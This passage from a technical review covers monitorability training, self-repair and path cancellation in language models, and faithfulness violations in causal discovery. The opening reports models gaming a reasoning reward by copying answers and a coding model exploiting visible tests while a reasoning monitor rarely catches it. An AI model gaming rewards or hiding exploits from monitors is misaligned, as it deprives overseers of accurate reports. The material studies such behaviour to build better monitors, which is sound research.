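A model could in principle raise the reward without making its reasoning more useful, so Anwar and colleagues stress-tested a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. When the prompt told it that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of reasoning texts that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The information estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064, while coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52. Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward, since a judge labelled only about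 1% of cases as deliberate gaming. But the copying suggests that the estimate can rise without the reasoning improving.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) turn the same idea into a separate stage of training, with no task reward or monitor feedback. They concentrate the reward on the least informative reasoning. They also limit how much the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can change, which discourages the model from giving its words new, private meanings.

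They first used this stage to repair models whose reasoning had become less informative because of earlier training. One was GPT-OSS-120B, which had been trained to shorten its reasoning. On a set of difficult science questions, the repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, a combined score for completeness and readability, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

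Another was a coding model that often passed the visible tests with solutions that failed hidden ones, and a monitor reading the model's reasoning rarely detected this.

| | Before | After, with the limit | After, without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that pass only the visible tests | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Correct solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Share of such outputs the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
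| False alarms on other outputs | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

With the limit, the share of all outputs that exploited the tests and escaped the monitor fell from about 85% to about 17%, mostly because the model exploited the tests less often. The share would have fallen to about 26% even if the monitor's catch rate had stayed at 1.4%. After the repair, the monitor still missed more than three in five of the remaining exploits.

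The training also helped a model that had not been degraded in this way. On three safety benchmarks, a monitor read part of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, where guessing scores 50%) rose from 60.5% to 70.2% on the first benchmark, from 64.1% to 67.4% on the second and from 61.3% to 66.1% on the third. The rate of unsafe responses barely changed on the third benchmark, so safer behaviour does not explain the improvement there.

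Like a penalty, this reward acts only on the dependence it measures. The information that reasoning carries about an output is the sum of what it carries about the monitored feature and what it carries about everything else, so the total can rise while the relevant part stays the same. The evidence that the training makes reasoning matter more to the answer is also weaker than the evidence that it makes reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* measures the share of reasoning texts with at least one passage that changes the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the model with shortened reasoning, this share rose from 37.4% (95% interval 30.8–43.9%) to 41.9% (34.8–49.0%), but the intervals overlap widely.

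## Compensation between components inside trained networks

Penalizing a monitored dependence during training directly favors causal paths that cancel. Ordinary language-model training has no such penalty, yet disabling part of a trained model often changes its output much less than researchers expect. This may be because the paths from that part to the output already cancel, because other parts of the model respond to the damage, or because the method measures the effect badly.

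### Ablation and activation patching

A language model adds the outputs of its attention heads and MLPs to a running sum. After the last layer, it rescales this sum to a standard size (normalisation) and converts it into logits, one score for each possible next token. If the rescaling factor is held fixed, each logit is a sum of contributions from these components. A component's contribution to a logit is its direct effect. It can also affect the logit indirectly, because later components take the running sum as input.

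Researchers measure a component's total effect by overwriting its output and letting the rest of the model run. In ablation, the replacement carries no information about the current text. It may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated text. In activation patching, the replacement is the component's output on a matched text that differs in some chosen respect.

A common test is indirect object identification. Researchers give the model an incomplete sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". They record the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Replacing an attention head's output with its output on a sentence about other people shows how much of this difference depends on the head.

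Interventions are necessary here because every activation is a function of the input, so two components can be correlated simply by responding to the same text.

### The Hydra effect and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since the removal should also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's preferred token. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that had been lowering that token's logit also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

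A toy model in the paper distinguishes erasure from self-repair. A component x copies the input u, a later component f reads both u and x, and the output is y = x + f. In erasure, f always equals −x. In self-repair, f is zero as long as x equals u, and becomes u if an experimenter changes x.

| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of f in the intact model | −u | 0 |
| Output y in the intact model | 0 | u |
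| Contribution of f after setting x to 0 | 0 | u |
| Output y after setting x to 0 | 0 | u |

Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both erasure and self-repair, but only erasure is a path cancellation. In erasure, x varies across inputs and f offsets the variation, so y is independent of x. In self-repair, y varies with x in ordinary data, and x looks unimportant only when the experiment sets it to zero.

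The Chinchilla model showed both patterns. The compensation tracked the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the compensation at that layer came from MLPs reducing their erasure. The cancellation was still far from complete. If paths in the intact model offset 70% of an effect and the noise stayed the same, an analyst would need about 11 times as many observations to detect the remaining 30% as to detect the full effect. The near-violations in earlier examples needed thousands of times as many.

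Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the gap between the change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect when a head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

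Part of the repair came from normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the running sum smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number and everything left in the sum counts for more. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. This offset comes from the architecture, so the network does not have to learn it.

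They also found neurons in the last MLP layer that erase part of a head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7x, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x, and the missing 0.7x looks like repair. In Llama-7B, the most active such neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But different neurons compensated on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most for a given head on more than 16% of tokens. These neurons probably lower the logits of particular predictions, regardless of which head raised them.

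### Counterweights in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had concluded was unlikely. In their view, the compensating components oppose a signal all the time, and ablation only removes that signal. To test this, they varied the signal in steps, because a single ablation compares only two states and can't settle the question.

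In one study, four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict.

They then set the core to a chosen dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value it takes on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two. At each dose they measured the contribution of later components by replacing a component's activation with its value on the partner statement and recording how far the verdict weakened. A backup that switches on only after damage would stay flat over part of this range and then rise. A component that responds in proportion to the signal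 gives a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the component contributes from sources other than the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay, which reinforces the core. Suppose a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −3. It contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the core carries no signal, and 4 when the signal is reversed. An experimenter who saw only the rise from −2 to 1 might think the component had started compensating for the damage.

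Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The strength of a component's response had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how well its input weights lined up with the core's output, which suggests that the opposition is built into the model's weights. The models showed the same response before instruction tuning.

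For path cancellation, the slope matters more than the contribution in the intact model. A component with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing at the normal dose, as an idle backup would, but it still responds to the ordinary difference between true and false statements. Its response offsets part of the core's direct effect. The doses from −1 to 1 span that difference, so these experiments are good evidence of cancellation in normal operation.

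These results do not show complete cancellation, and the experiment was very unlikely to detect it, because a neuron qualified as a core only if it reliably supported the verdict. That rule excludes any neuron whose counterweights fully cancelled its effect. The 81 components were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ among other components. The main experiments cover only one task at one position in the text.

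The dose scale also shows why standard ablations can mislead. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2, well past full reversal. The experimenter meant to remove the signal but has strengthened the opposite one, and the network is compensating for an activation that neither statement produces.

Ahmad and colleagues find that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This need not contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30% figure, which measures normalisation as a share of a head's direct effect. Also, removing a head usually shrinks the running sum, while replacing a neuron's value with its value on another statement may not.

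### Suppression and backup measured separately

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured opposition and backup in the same experiment. They ablated retrieval heads, which find the correct name in the sentence and raise its logit. Other heads perform copy suppression, which lowers the logit of a name the model is about to predict. The loss at the output, H, is

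H = D − R − B − N

Here D is the direct contribution removed, R is the suppression released, B is the net change in all other components' contributions, and N is the effect of normalisation.

In GPT-2 XL, the suppression heads subtract 0.41 logits in the intact model, about 9% of the final difference between the names. When the researchers ablated the ten strongest retrieval heads, suppression fell by 0.32 logits and the other components added 0.51, more than half of the 0.97 logits of apparent compensation. Normalisation accounts for the remaining 0.14.

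The balance differs among the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data in the same order. In the experiments below, the researchers removed similar direct contributions from each model, then repeated the ablation with selected heads frozen at their original outputs. All figures are in logits.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with backup heads frozen | Loss with backup and suppression heads frozen |
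|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The negative loss means the smallest model did slightly better without the retrieval heads. Its suppression heads account for most of the offset, since freezing them as well raises the loss from 0.08 to 0.73. In the largest model, more than two thirds of the removed contribution shows up as a loss at the output.

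Suppression is also weaker in larger models. In the intact models, it equals about 25% of the final difference between the names at 410 million parameters and about 5% at 12 billion. In a separate comparison, when ablation removed 0.5 logits from each model, the release of suppression made up for about 73% of the loss in the smallest model and just over 10% in the largest. If suppression offset the same shares of ordinary variation in the retrieval heads, and nothing else changed, detecting the heads' effect in the smallest model would take about 14 times as many observations as it would without the offset. In the largest, it would take about 1.2 times as many.

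It is less clear whether the backup heads also cancel paths in normal operation. Freezing them shows that they respond to the ablation, but zeroing a head may push its output outside the usual range. A dose experiment on the same heads could show whether they also respond to ordinary variation.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) search for backup components directly in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They remove a primary set of components, then rank the others by how much more ablating each one matters than it did before. In the name task, adding the heads they found to an incomplete circuit (a set of components meant to account for a behaviour) reduced a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The method also outperformed matched random additions on all eight models outside the GPT-2 family. A component can therefore become much more important after others are removed, but this increase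 alone does not show whether the component was opposing the primary set beforehand.

### When an effect depends on the rest of the model

Patching can also give a small effect because the component matters in one context and not in another. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare two ways of patching. Noising runs the model on the clean text and gives one component its value from the corrupted text. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted text and restores one component to its clean value. The difference between the two measured effects is the interaction between the component and the rest of the model:

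noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

One study measured all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 pairs of texts from the name task. Restoring one head that helps copy the correct name (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575 on the corrupted texts. Corrupting the same head on the clean texts (noising) lowered the difference by only 0.294. The interaction, which is the second effect minus the first, was therefore −2.281. The head ranks first by denoising but twelfth by noising, the more common method.

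When paths cancel exactly in a linear system, the component's total effect is zero regardless of the rest of the system, so noising and denoising both have zero effect and there is no interaction. By contrast, a small noising effect alongside a large denoising effect is a sign that other components can perform the same function.

Interactions can also make a whole group of heads switch from helping the model to hurting it. Ablating the 26 heads in the known circuit for the name task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so they normally help the model, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, so in that state they push the model towards the wrong name.

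The heads that earlier work grouped as backups behaved differently from one another in the same measurements. One had a noising effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the researchers ablated the main name-copying heads. Another's effect went from −0.36 to 0.24, so it reduced support for the correct answer until the main heads were ablated. Three others had almost the same effect with or without the main heads, with interactions of at most 0.02. Those three did not act as backups for the main heads in this experiment, although they copy names in a similar way.

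Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the rest of the model responds linearly over the relevant range. Otherwise, it tends to grow with the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. When the texts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 Small's heads correlated at 0.996. The correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium on the name task, where the texts differed more, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a number-comparison task.

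This problem can be absent from models built to test interpretability methods. In 99 of 129 small transformers that a compiler built from known programs, the interactions were essentially zero for every component and input pair. A method that works on those models could still give wrong results for components in a trained model.

### Approximation error that resembles cancellation

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a text of 1,024 tokens, so testing them all is impractical. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects at once from the slope of the output with respect to each activation:

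estimated effect = slope × change in the activation

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that attribution patching (AtP) can miss important components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If AtP overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

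Their remedy is to block the slope's route through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, which breaks up any cancellation that depends on a particular layer. They tested it on neurons in Pythia-12B with a single pair of prompts about cities and countries. For the three most serious misses it corrected, the ratios of direct to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77.

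A ratio of 12.2 means the total effect is about 8% of the direct effect, so the indirect routes offset roughly 92% of the direct effect (or 108%, if they overshot). The direct and indirect effects therefore nearly cancel in the intact model, although the estimation error made the cancellation look even closer to complete. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

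Some such cases are likely to arise by chance among so many neurons, so they do not show that training favours cancellation. If the ratio of indirect to direct effect were spread evenly between −2 and 2, about 4% of neurons would have a total effect no more than 8% of their direct effect. Kramár and colleagues also found that these cancellations tended to depend on the particular pair of prompts. Averaging over many pairs made the correction less useful. Cancellation on only some inputs does not make two variables independent across inputs.

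Attribution patching can also report a small effect when no paths cancel at all. If the output is the square of an activation, the slope at zero is zero, so the estimated effect of raising the activation from 0 to 1 is zero. The true effect is 1. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct for this by adding a term for curvature, or how quickly the slope changes:

corrected effect = slope × change + ½ × curvature × change²

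They show that the curvature that matters comes mainly from the rest of the network. This curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, far larger than with no correction.

They tested their method on models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The next table shows selected results. The error is averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects.

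| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The five-step version divides the change into smaller parts and updates the slope and curvature for each one. It reduces the error in every row, but most of the error on factual recall remains. In Pythia-410M, the single-step estimate was worse because the change in activation was too large for one step.

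In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked seventh by actual patching but twenty-seventh by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to twelfth. Zhang and Wang offer a warning score, half the curvature term's full size divided by the estimated effect, which was 1.32 for this head. At a threshold of 0.3 in Pythia-410M, the score flagged 89% of estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. Flagged components need actual patching before a small estimate can count as evidence of cancellation.

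### Whether training selects for opposition

Opposing contributions are common in normal operation. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the contributions for and against the predicted token in 18 models. The total against it was a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Oskin attributes the opposing contributions mainly to how layers carry and organise information in the running sum. In a model the size of GPT-2 Small, keeping eight components at a position and zeroing the rest was enough to produce the same token.

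Opposition on this scale can arise without selection. If 3,000 components made contributions of equal size with random signs, the negative contributions would total about 27 times the typical size of the net contribution. Opposition also does not establish path cancellation, because two components can push in opposite directions without either affecting the other. Even if both receive the same input, one may contribute a constant amount while the other varies, so that nothing offsets the variation.

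Backup behaviour is also hard to explain as something training rewards directly. The Chinchilla model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training, so there was no obvious training pressure to compensate for missing components. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent might occasionally break components, creating a "natural dropout". Rushing and Nanda instead propose that each layer refines a draft prediction held in the running sum. In their account, a later head that can copy names does so only if no earlier head already has. Backup would then be a by-product of how work is divided between layers.

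The evidence that training selects for compensation is stronger for copy suppression. Gupta and colleagues read off the prediction after each layer and found that the four smaller Pythia models favour the correct name more strongly at an intermediate layer than at the output. The two largest do not overshoot in this way. In four models examined at several stages of training, suppression broadly rose and fell with the overshoot. This fits the idea that training develops suppression to correct an exaggerated prediction, but the researchers did not change the overshoot to see whether suppression followed.

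A toy model shows when a loss would favour this kind of correction. An early component affects a logit with strength d, and a later one responds with strength g. The loss is (d + g − t)², where t is the best total strength for prediction. Suppose other tasks fix d at 1, but t is 0.8 for this task. Training then sets g to −0.2, which leaves 80% of the direct effect because the signal is useful for prediction.

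If training can adjust both strengths freely, the loss depends only on their sum. Gradient descent with equal step sizes changes both by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. If d starts at 1 and g at −1, with t = 0.5, training ends at d = 1.25 and g = −0.75. The components oppose each other only because of their initial values. Adding even a small penalty on d² + g² removes the opposition, because the loss is then lowest when d and g are equal.

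Full cancellation is the best outcome in this model when t = 0 and d is fixed. These conditions could arise if later layers depend on a component's output for another purpose but its direct effect on a logit is unwanted. Training would then set g to −d, or slightly short of it if large weights are penalised. Ordinary training can therefore favour nearly complete cancellation even when no variable is monitored. Experiments that start from components with large effects on the output, such as the core neurons in the true-or-false task, are poorly suited to finding such cases.

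## How much of parameter space lies near a violation

Most of the cancellations described so far are incomplete, so they only nearly violate faithfulness. A near-violation matters in practice when the dependence is too weak to detect in the available sample. Large or dense graphs usually contain at least one such dependence, even when all their parameters are drawn at random.

Even a moderate dependence can go undetected in a small sample. Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026), in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, describe three fair coins and a variable Y. The probability that Y is 1 is 90% if exactly one coin shows heads and 10% otherwise. Y is therefore 1 in 30% of cases when the first coin shows heads and in 50% when it shows tails. This correlation of about −0.2 takes about 190 observations to detect. With 100 observations,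 a standard search method found on average only 28% of the coins that Y depends on. With 1,000, it found them all. The distribution is faithful at both sample sizes, so Lee and colleagues call this kind of failure an empirical violation.

### Correct in the limit, at no particular sample size

The error rate of search procedures that assume faithfulness is guaranteed to approach zero as the sample grows without limit. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, showed that this guarantee does not apply to any finite sample, however large.

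One of their examples has the same equations as the triangle, but the third variable is a hidden common cause instead of a mediator. X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes and Y is later disease. The hidden cause Z increases smoking by 0.9 and reduces disease by 0.8, in standardised units, while smoking increases disease by 0.72. Since 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, smoking and disease are independent.

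An analyst who assumes faithfulness concludes from this independence that smoking has no effect. If the data show a dependence, the analyst has to answer "no conclusion", because Z could account for it. If the effect of smoking differs slightly from 0.72, faithfulness holds, and enough data will reveal the dependence and prevent the wrong conclusion. The last column uses the earlier formula for 80% power.

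| Effect of smoking | Correlation with disease | Observations needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.01 | about 78,500 |
| 0.721 | 0.001 | about 7.85 million |
| 0.7201 | 0.0001 | about 785 million |

The procedure is pointwise consistent, meaning that for each model its chance of error falls to zero as the sample grows. Uniform consistency is stricter because it requires a single sample size that keeps the chance of error low for every model, except those whose effect is smaller than some chosen amount. No sample size does this for the table above, since one could always add a row that needs a larger sample.

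Robins and colleagues prove that no test in this setting is uniformly consistent, except one that never settles on an answer. This is because, for any sample size, some faithful model with a large effect produces data practically indistinguishable from those of a model with no effect. For the same reason, no procedure gives valid confidence intervals that eventually exclude false values of the effect.

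The difficulty disappears if Z takes only a few values and the analyst records it and knows the order of the variables. It also disappears if X is randomised, because Z then no longer influences X. Randomising X alone does not help in the original triangle, where both routes are causal.

### A minimum size for every dependence

*Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012; first presented in 2003) proposed λ-strong-faithfulness to restore the guarantee. For example, if the variables are normally distributed and λ is 0.05, then whichever other variables the analyst holds constant, any two variables with an open path between them must have a correlation greater than 0.05 in absolute value.

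Under this assumption, the PC algorithm is uniformly consistent without modification. A graph has finitely many partial correlations, and each is now either zero or larger than λ. A sample large enough to distinguish zero from λ reliably is therefore large enough to test all of them.

The sampling error of a correlation is about 1/√n, so the smallest usable λ shrinks at the same rate as the sample grows. At 80% power it is about 2.8/√n for a single test. Uhler and colleagues note that large graphs need a bigger margin, of the order of

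√(d × log p / n)

where p is the number of variables and d is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has. The extra factor reflects the number of tests, since one wrong result can spoil the graph.

A fixed λ also rules out some structures altogether. Zhang and Spirtes point out that if a variable has three independent causes, its correlations with them cannot all exceed 1/√3, or about 0.58, because their squares add up to at most 1. By the same reasoning, a variable with 10,000 independent causes must have a correlation of 0.01 or less with at least one of them. Many units in a neural network have thousands of inputs, although those inputs are rarely independent.

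Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, conclude that the measure-zero argument usually offered for ordinary faithfulness cannot defend the stronger assumption of λ-strong-faithfulness. At any fixed λ, the violations fill a positive volume of parameter space. Zhang and Spirtes show that for any single graph and any probability density over its parameters, a small enough λ makes violations as improbable as one likes. But that λ may be so small that no available sample could detect a correlation of its size.

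### Surfaces with thickness

Uhler and colleagues study this volume in linear models where every noise term has variance 1 and every coefficient is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so the share of parameter space that violates the condition equals the probability of a violation.

λ-strong-faithfulness excludes each surface of exact independence, such as b = −ac in the triangle, and a layer on both sides of it. For example, with a = 0.5, c = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, it excludes every b between about −0.53 and −0.27, where the correlation between X and Y is at most 0.1 in absolute value.

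In the triangle at λ = 0.01, the layer around b = −ac takes up about 1.1% of parameter space. There are six such layers, two for each pair of variables (one with the third variable held constant and one without), and together they take up about 6%. These figures come from a direct calculation, not from their paper.

Larger graphs have many more surfaces, because the number of possible independence statements grows quickly and, in a dense graph, nearly all of them correspond to possible violations. The surfaces also become more curved, because the polynomials that define them have more terms and higher degrees. A curved surface can cross the space of possible coefficients several times, so it can have more area than a flat one, and more of the space can lie near it. Crofton's formula limits the area of such a surface to a constant times the degree of its polynomial.

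The layers vary in thickness. Where a surface crosses itself, for instance, the correlation changes slowly with distance from the surface, so it stays below λ in more of the surrounding space. Uhler and colleagues combine the number of surfaces, their degrees and a limit on their thickness into an upper bound on the volume for any graph. The bound contains constants that nobody knows how to calculate, so it explains why the volume grows but gives no percentages.

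### Lower bounds for trees, rings and parallel routes

For three families of graphs, Uhler and colleagues prove lower bounds that do give percentages. In each family, the share of parameter space that violates λ-strong-faithfulness is at least

1 − (1 − λ)^N

where N depends on the graph. The table gives the results for λ = 0.01.

| Graph | N | Share in violation, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, 10 variables | 9 | 9% |
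| Tree, 100 variables | 99 | 63% |
| Ring, 10 variables | 46 | 37% |
| Parallel routes, 10 variables | 1,032 | over 99.9% |

In a tree, every variable except the root has exactly one direct cause, so only one path joins any two variables and nothing can cancel. All of the violations come from weak arrows or long chains of moderate ones. A coefficient drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has a 1% chance of being within 0.01 of zero. A tree with 100 variables has 99 coefficients, so the chance that at least one is that weak is 63%.

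The ring has a chain of arrows from the first variable to the last, plus an arrow directly from the first to the last. The triangle is the smallest such ring. Ten of the 46 terms come from weak arrows. The other 36 come from pairs among the first nine variables when the analyst holds the last one constant. The last variable is a collider, so holding it constant opens a second path between each pair, and the associations along the two paths can cancel.

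In the graph with parallel routes (a bipartite graph), the first variable affects eight intermediate variables, and each of those affects the last. Weak arrows account for only 16 of the 1,032 terms. The other 1,016 come from possible cancellations of the arrows from the first variable to the intermediates. For each of these arrows, holding the last variable constant opens a path back through the other seven intermediates, which can cancel the arrow. The analyst can also hold any selection of those seven constant, but the path is blocked again only when all seven are held constant. That leaves 127 of the 128 possible selections as potential cancellations for each of the eight arrows.

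A small neural network with one input, eight hidden units and one output has the same arrows. The bound does not apply to it directly, because hidden units normally have no noise of their own, but the comparison shows how quickly the number of possible cancellations grows when many components act in parallel.

Allowing larger coefficients only slowly reduces the share of parameter space in violation. If the coefficients range from −r to r, the bounds hold with λ/r in place of λ. With a range ten times as wide, at least 64% of parameter space is still in violation for the parallel routes. For the bound to fall to one half with the original range, λ would have to be about 0.0007, and a single test would then need about 17 million observations. With an eleventh variable, it would need about five times as many.

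Uhler and colleagues also calculate the bounds using only the independences that the PC algorithm relies on. This reduces the bound for the ring from 37% to about 25% but leaves the bounds for trees and parallel routes unchanged.

### Random graphs and strong arrows

These families are special, so Uhler and colleagues also simulated random graphs, generating 10,000 for each combination of size and density. They calculated the partial correlations from the coefficients, not from sampled data, so the results contain no sampling error. The next table shows the approximate shares for graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours per variable.

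| λ | Observations needed to detect a correlation of λ | Share of models in violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 785 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | about 78,500 | 90% |
| 0.001 | about 7.85 million | 70% |

With a sample 10,000 times larger, fewer than a third of the models no longer count as near a violation. The shares near a violation are even higher in graphs with more variables or arrows.

The violations would matter less if they involved only weak influences, which an analyst might be content to miss. To check this, Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations with minimum coefficient sizes of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in absolute value. This removed a large share of the violations in trees, because a path of three arrows with strengths of at least 0.5 has a product of at least 0.125, and a tree has no other path to offset it. The improvement was smaller in rings. It was negligible in the graphs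 with parallel routes and in dense random graphs, because strong arrows can cancel one another just as weak ones can.

The same problem appears in non-linear models. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) used small random neural networks as the mechanisms linking causes to effects. In sparse graphs with six variables, only about half of the models satisfied the condition at λ = 0.03, and about 20% did at λ = 0.1. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because Olko and colleagues measured dependence with rank correlations, which detect steady increases or decreases but can miss a U-shaped relationship. Some of the apparent violations may therefore be strong dependences that rank correlation missed.

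They also tested whether weak dependences lead to wrong graphs. For each of 90 datasets with five variables, they scored every possible graph, so that an incomplete search could not cause errors. The method recovered 6 of the 90 graphs from 80 observations, 26 from 250, 34 from 2,500 and 35 from 8,000. The estimated λ was around 0.2 for datasets that needed only 20 observations and below 0.05 for all those that needed 8,000. This correlation fits the theory, but the experiment did not vary λ separately from the datasets' other features.

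Kugler and colleagues report a similar pattern for a recent search algorithm, using 1,000 observations from graphs with 50 variables. Its accuracy fell rapidly as the average number of arrows per variable increased. When the graphs were dense, the true graph no longer had the best score, so a more thorough search would not have found it. They suggest that each partial correlation tends to shrink when a variable has many causes.

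### A condition that tolerates weak arrows

λ-strong-faithfulness forbids every weak arrow, which seems too much to ask when the aim is to avoid mistakes about strong ones. Spirtes and Zhang proposed a milder condition in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015). It applies only where three variables are all directly connected, and it requires the correlation between two of them to be at least k times the strength of the arrow that joins them. The requirement holds whichever other variables the analyst keeps constant, as long as the path through the third variable stays open.

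In the original triangle, this means the correlation between X and Y must be at least k|b|. The near-violation with b = −0.39 has a correlation of 0.0078, so it fails the condition for any k above 0.02. If b were only 0.001, the same correlation would easily pass. The condition therefore allows a small correlation between X and Y only if the arrow between them is weak.

Graphs without triangles satisfy the condition automatically. These include trees and the graphs with parallel routes, which were the worst case for λ-strong-faithfulness. The tradeoff is that the search procedure is more conservative and sometimes returns "can't tell".

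For a single triangle with uniform coefficients, about 0.9% of parameter space violates k-triangle-faithfulness at k = 0.01, compared with about 6% for λ-strong-faithfulness at λ = 0.01. This calculation is also original. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (Wang, 2023) instead gives a lower bound of 1 − (1 − k/2)⁴ for k-triangle-faithfulness, or about 2% at k = 0.01. That bound appears to be too high, because only three of the six correlations come under the condition and the excluded layer around each surface narrows as the arrow weakens.

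The advantage shrinks in dense graphs, where most arrows belong to several triangles. Wang simulated 10,000 graphs with ten variables and between five and nine neighbours each, and looked for the largest k for which all of them would satisfy the condition. On average it was 1.65 × 10⁻⁷. With a k that small, an arrow of strength 0.5 could leave a correlation of less than one ten-millionth and still satisfy the condition. But this figure describes the worst triangle among thousands of graphs, so we can infer little from it about a typical one.

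In a separate simulation with eight variables and k = 0.1, Wang examined which arrows were involved in violations. Violations became more common as arrow strength rose towards 0.5 and less common above that. A stronger arrow raises the minimum correlation needed to avoid a violation, but a very strong arrow is hard to offset through the other routes. In denser graphs, violations were spread more evenly across arrows of different strengths.

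### One chosen pair and trained coefficients

The high percentages are the chances of at least one failure anywhere in the graph. In the tree with 100 variables, the 63% comes from 99 arrows that each have a 1% chance of being too weak, so an analyst interested in one particular arrow faces a risk of only 1%. The 63% is relevant to someone who wants to reconstruct the whole graph or screen every component of a network for small effects. It is of little use for judging whether an agent's behaviour depends on one monitored variable that the analyst chose in advance.

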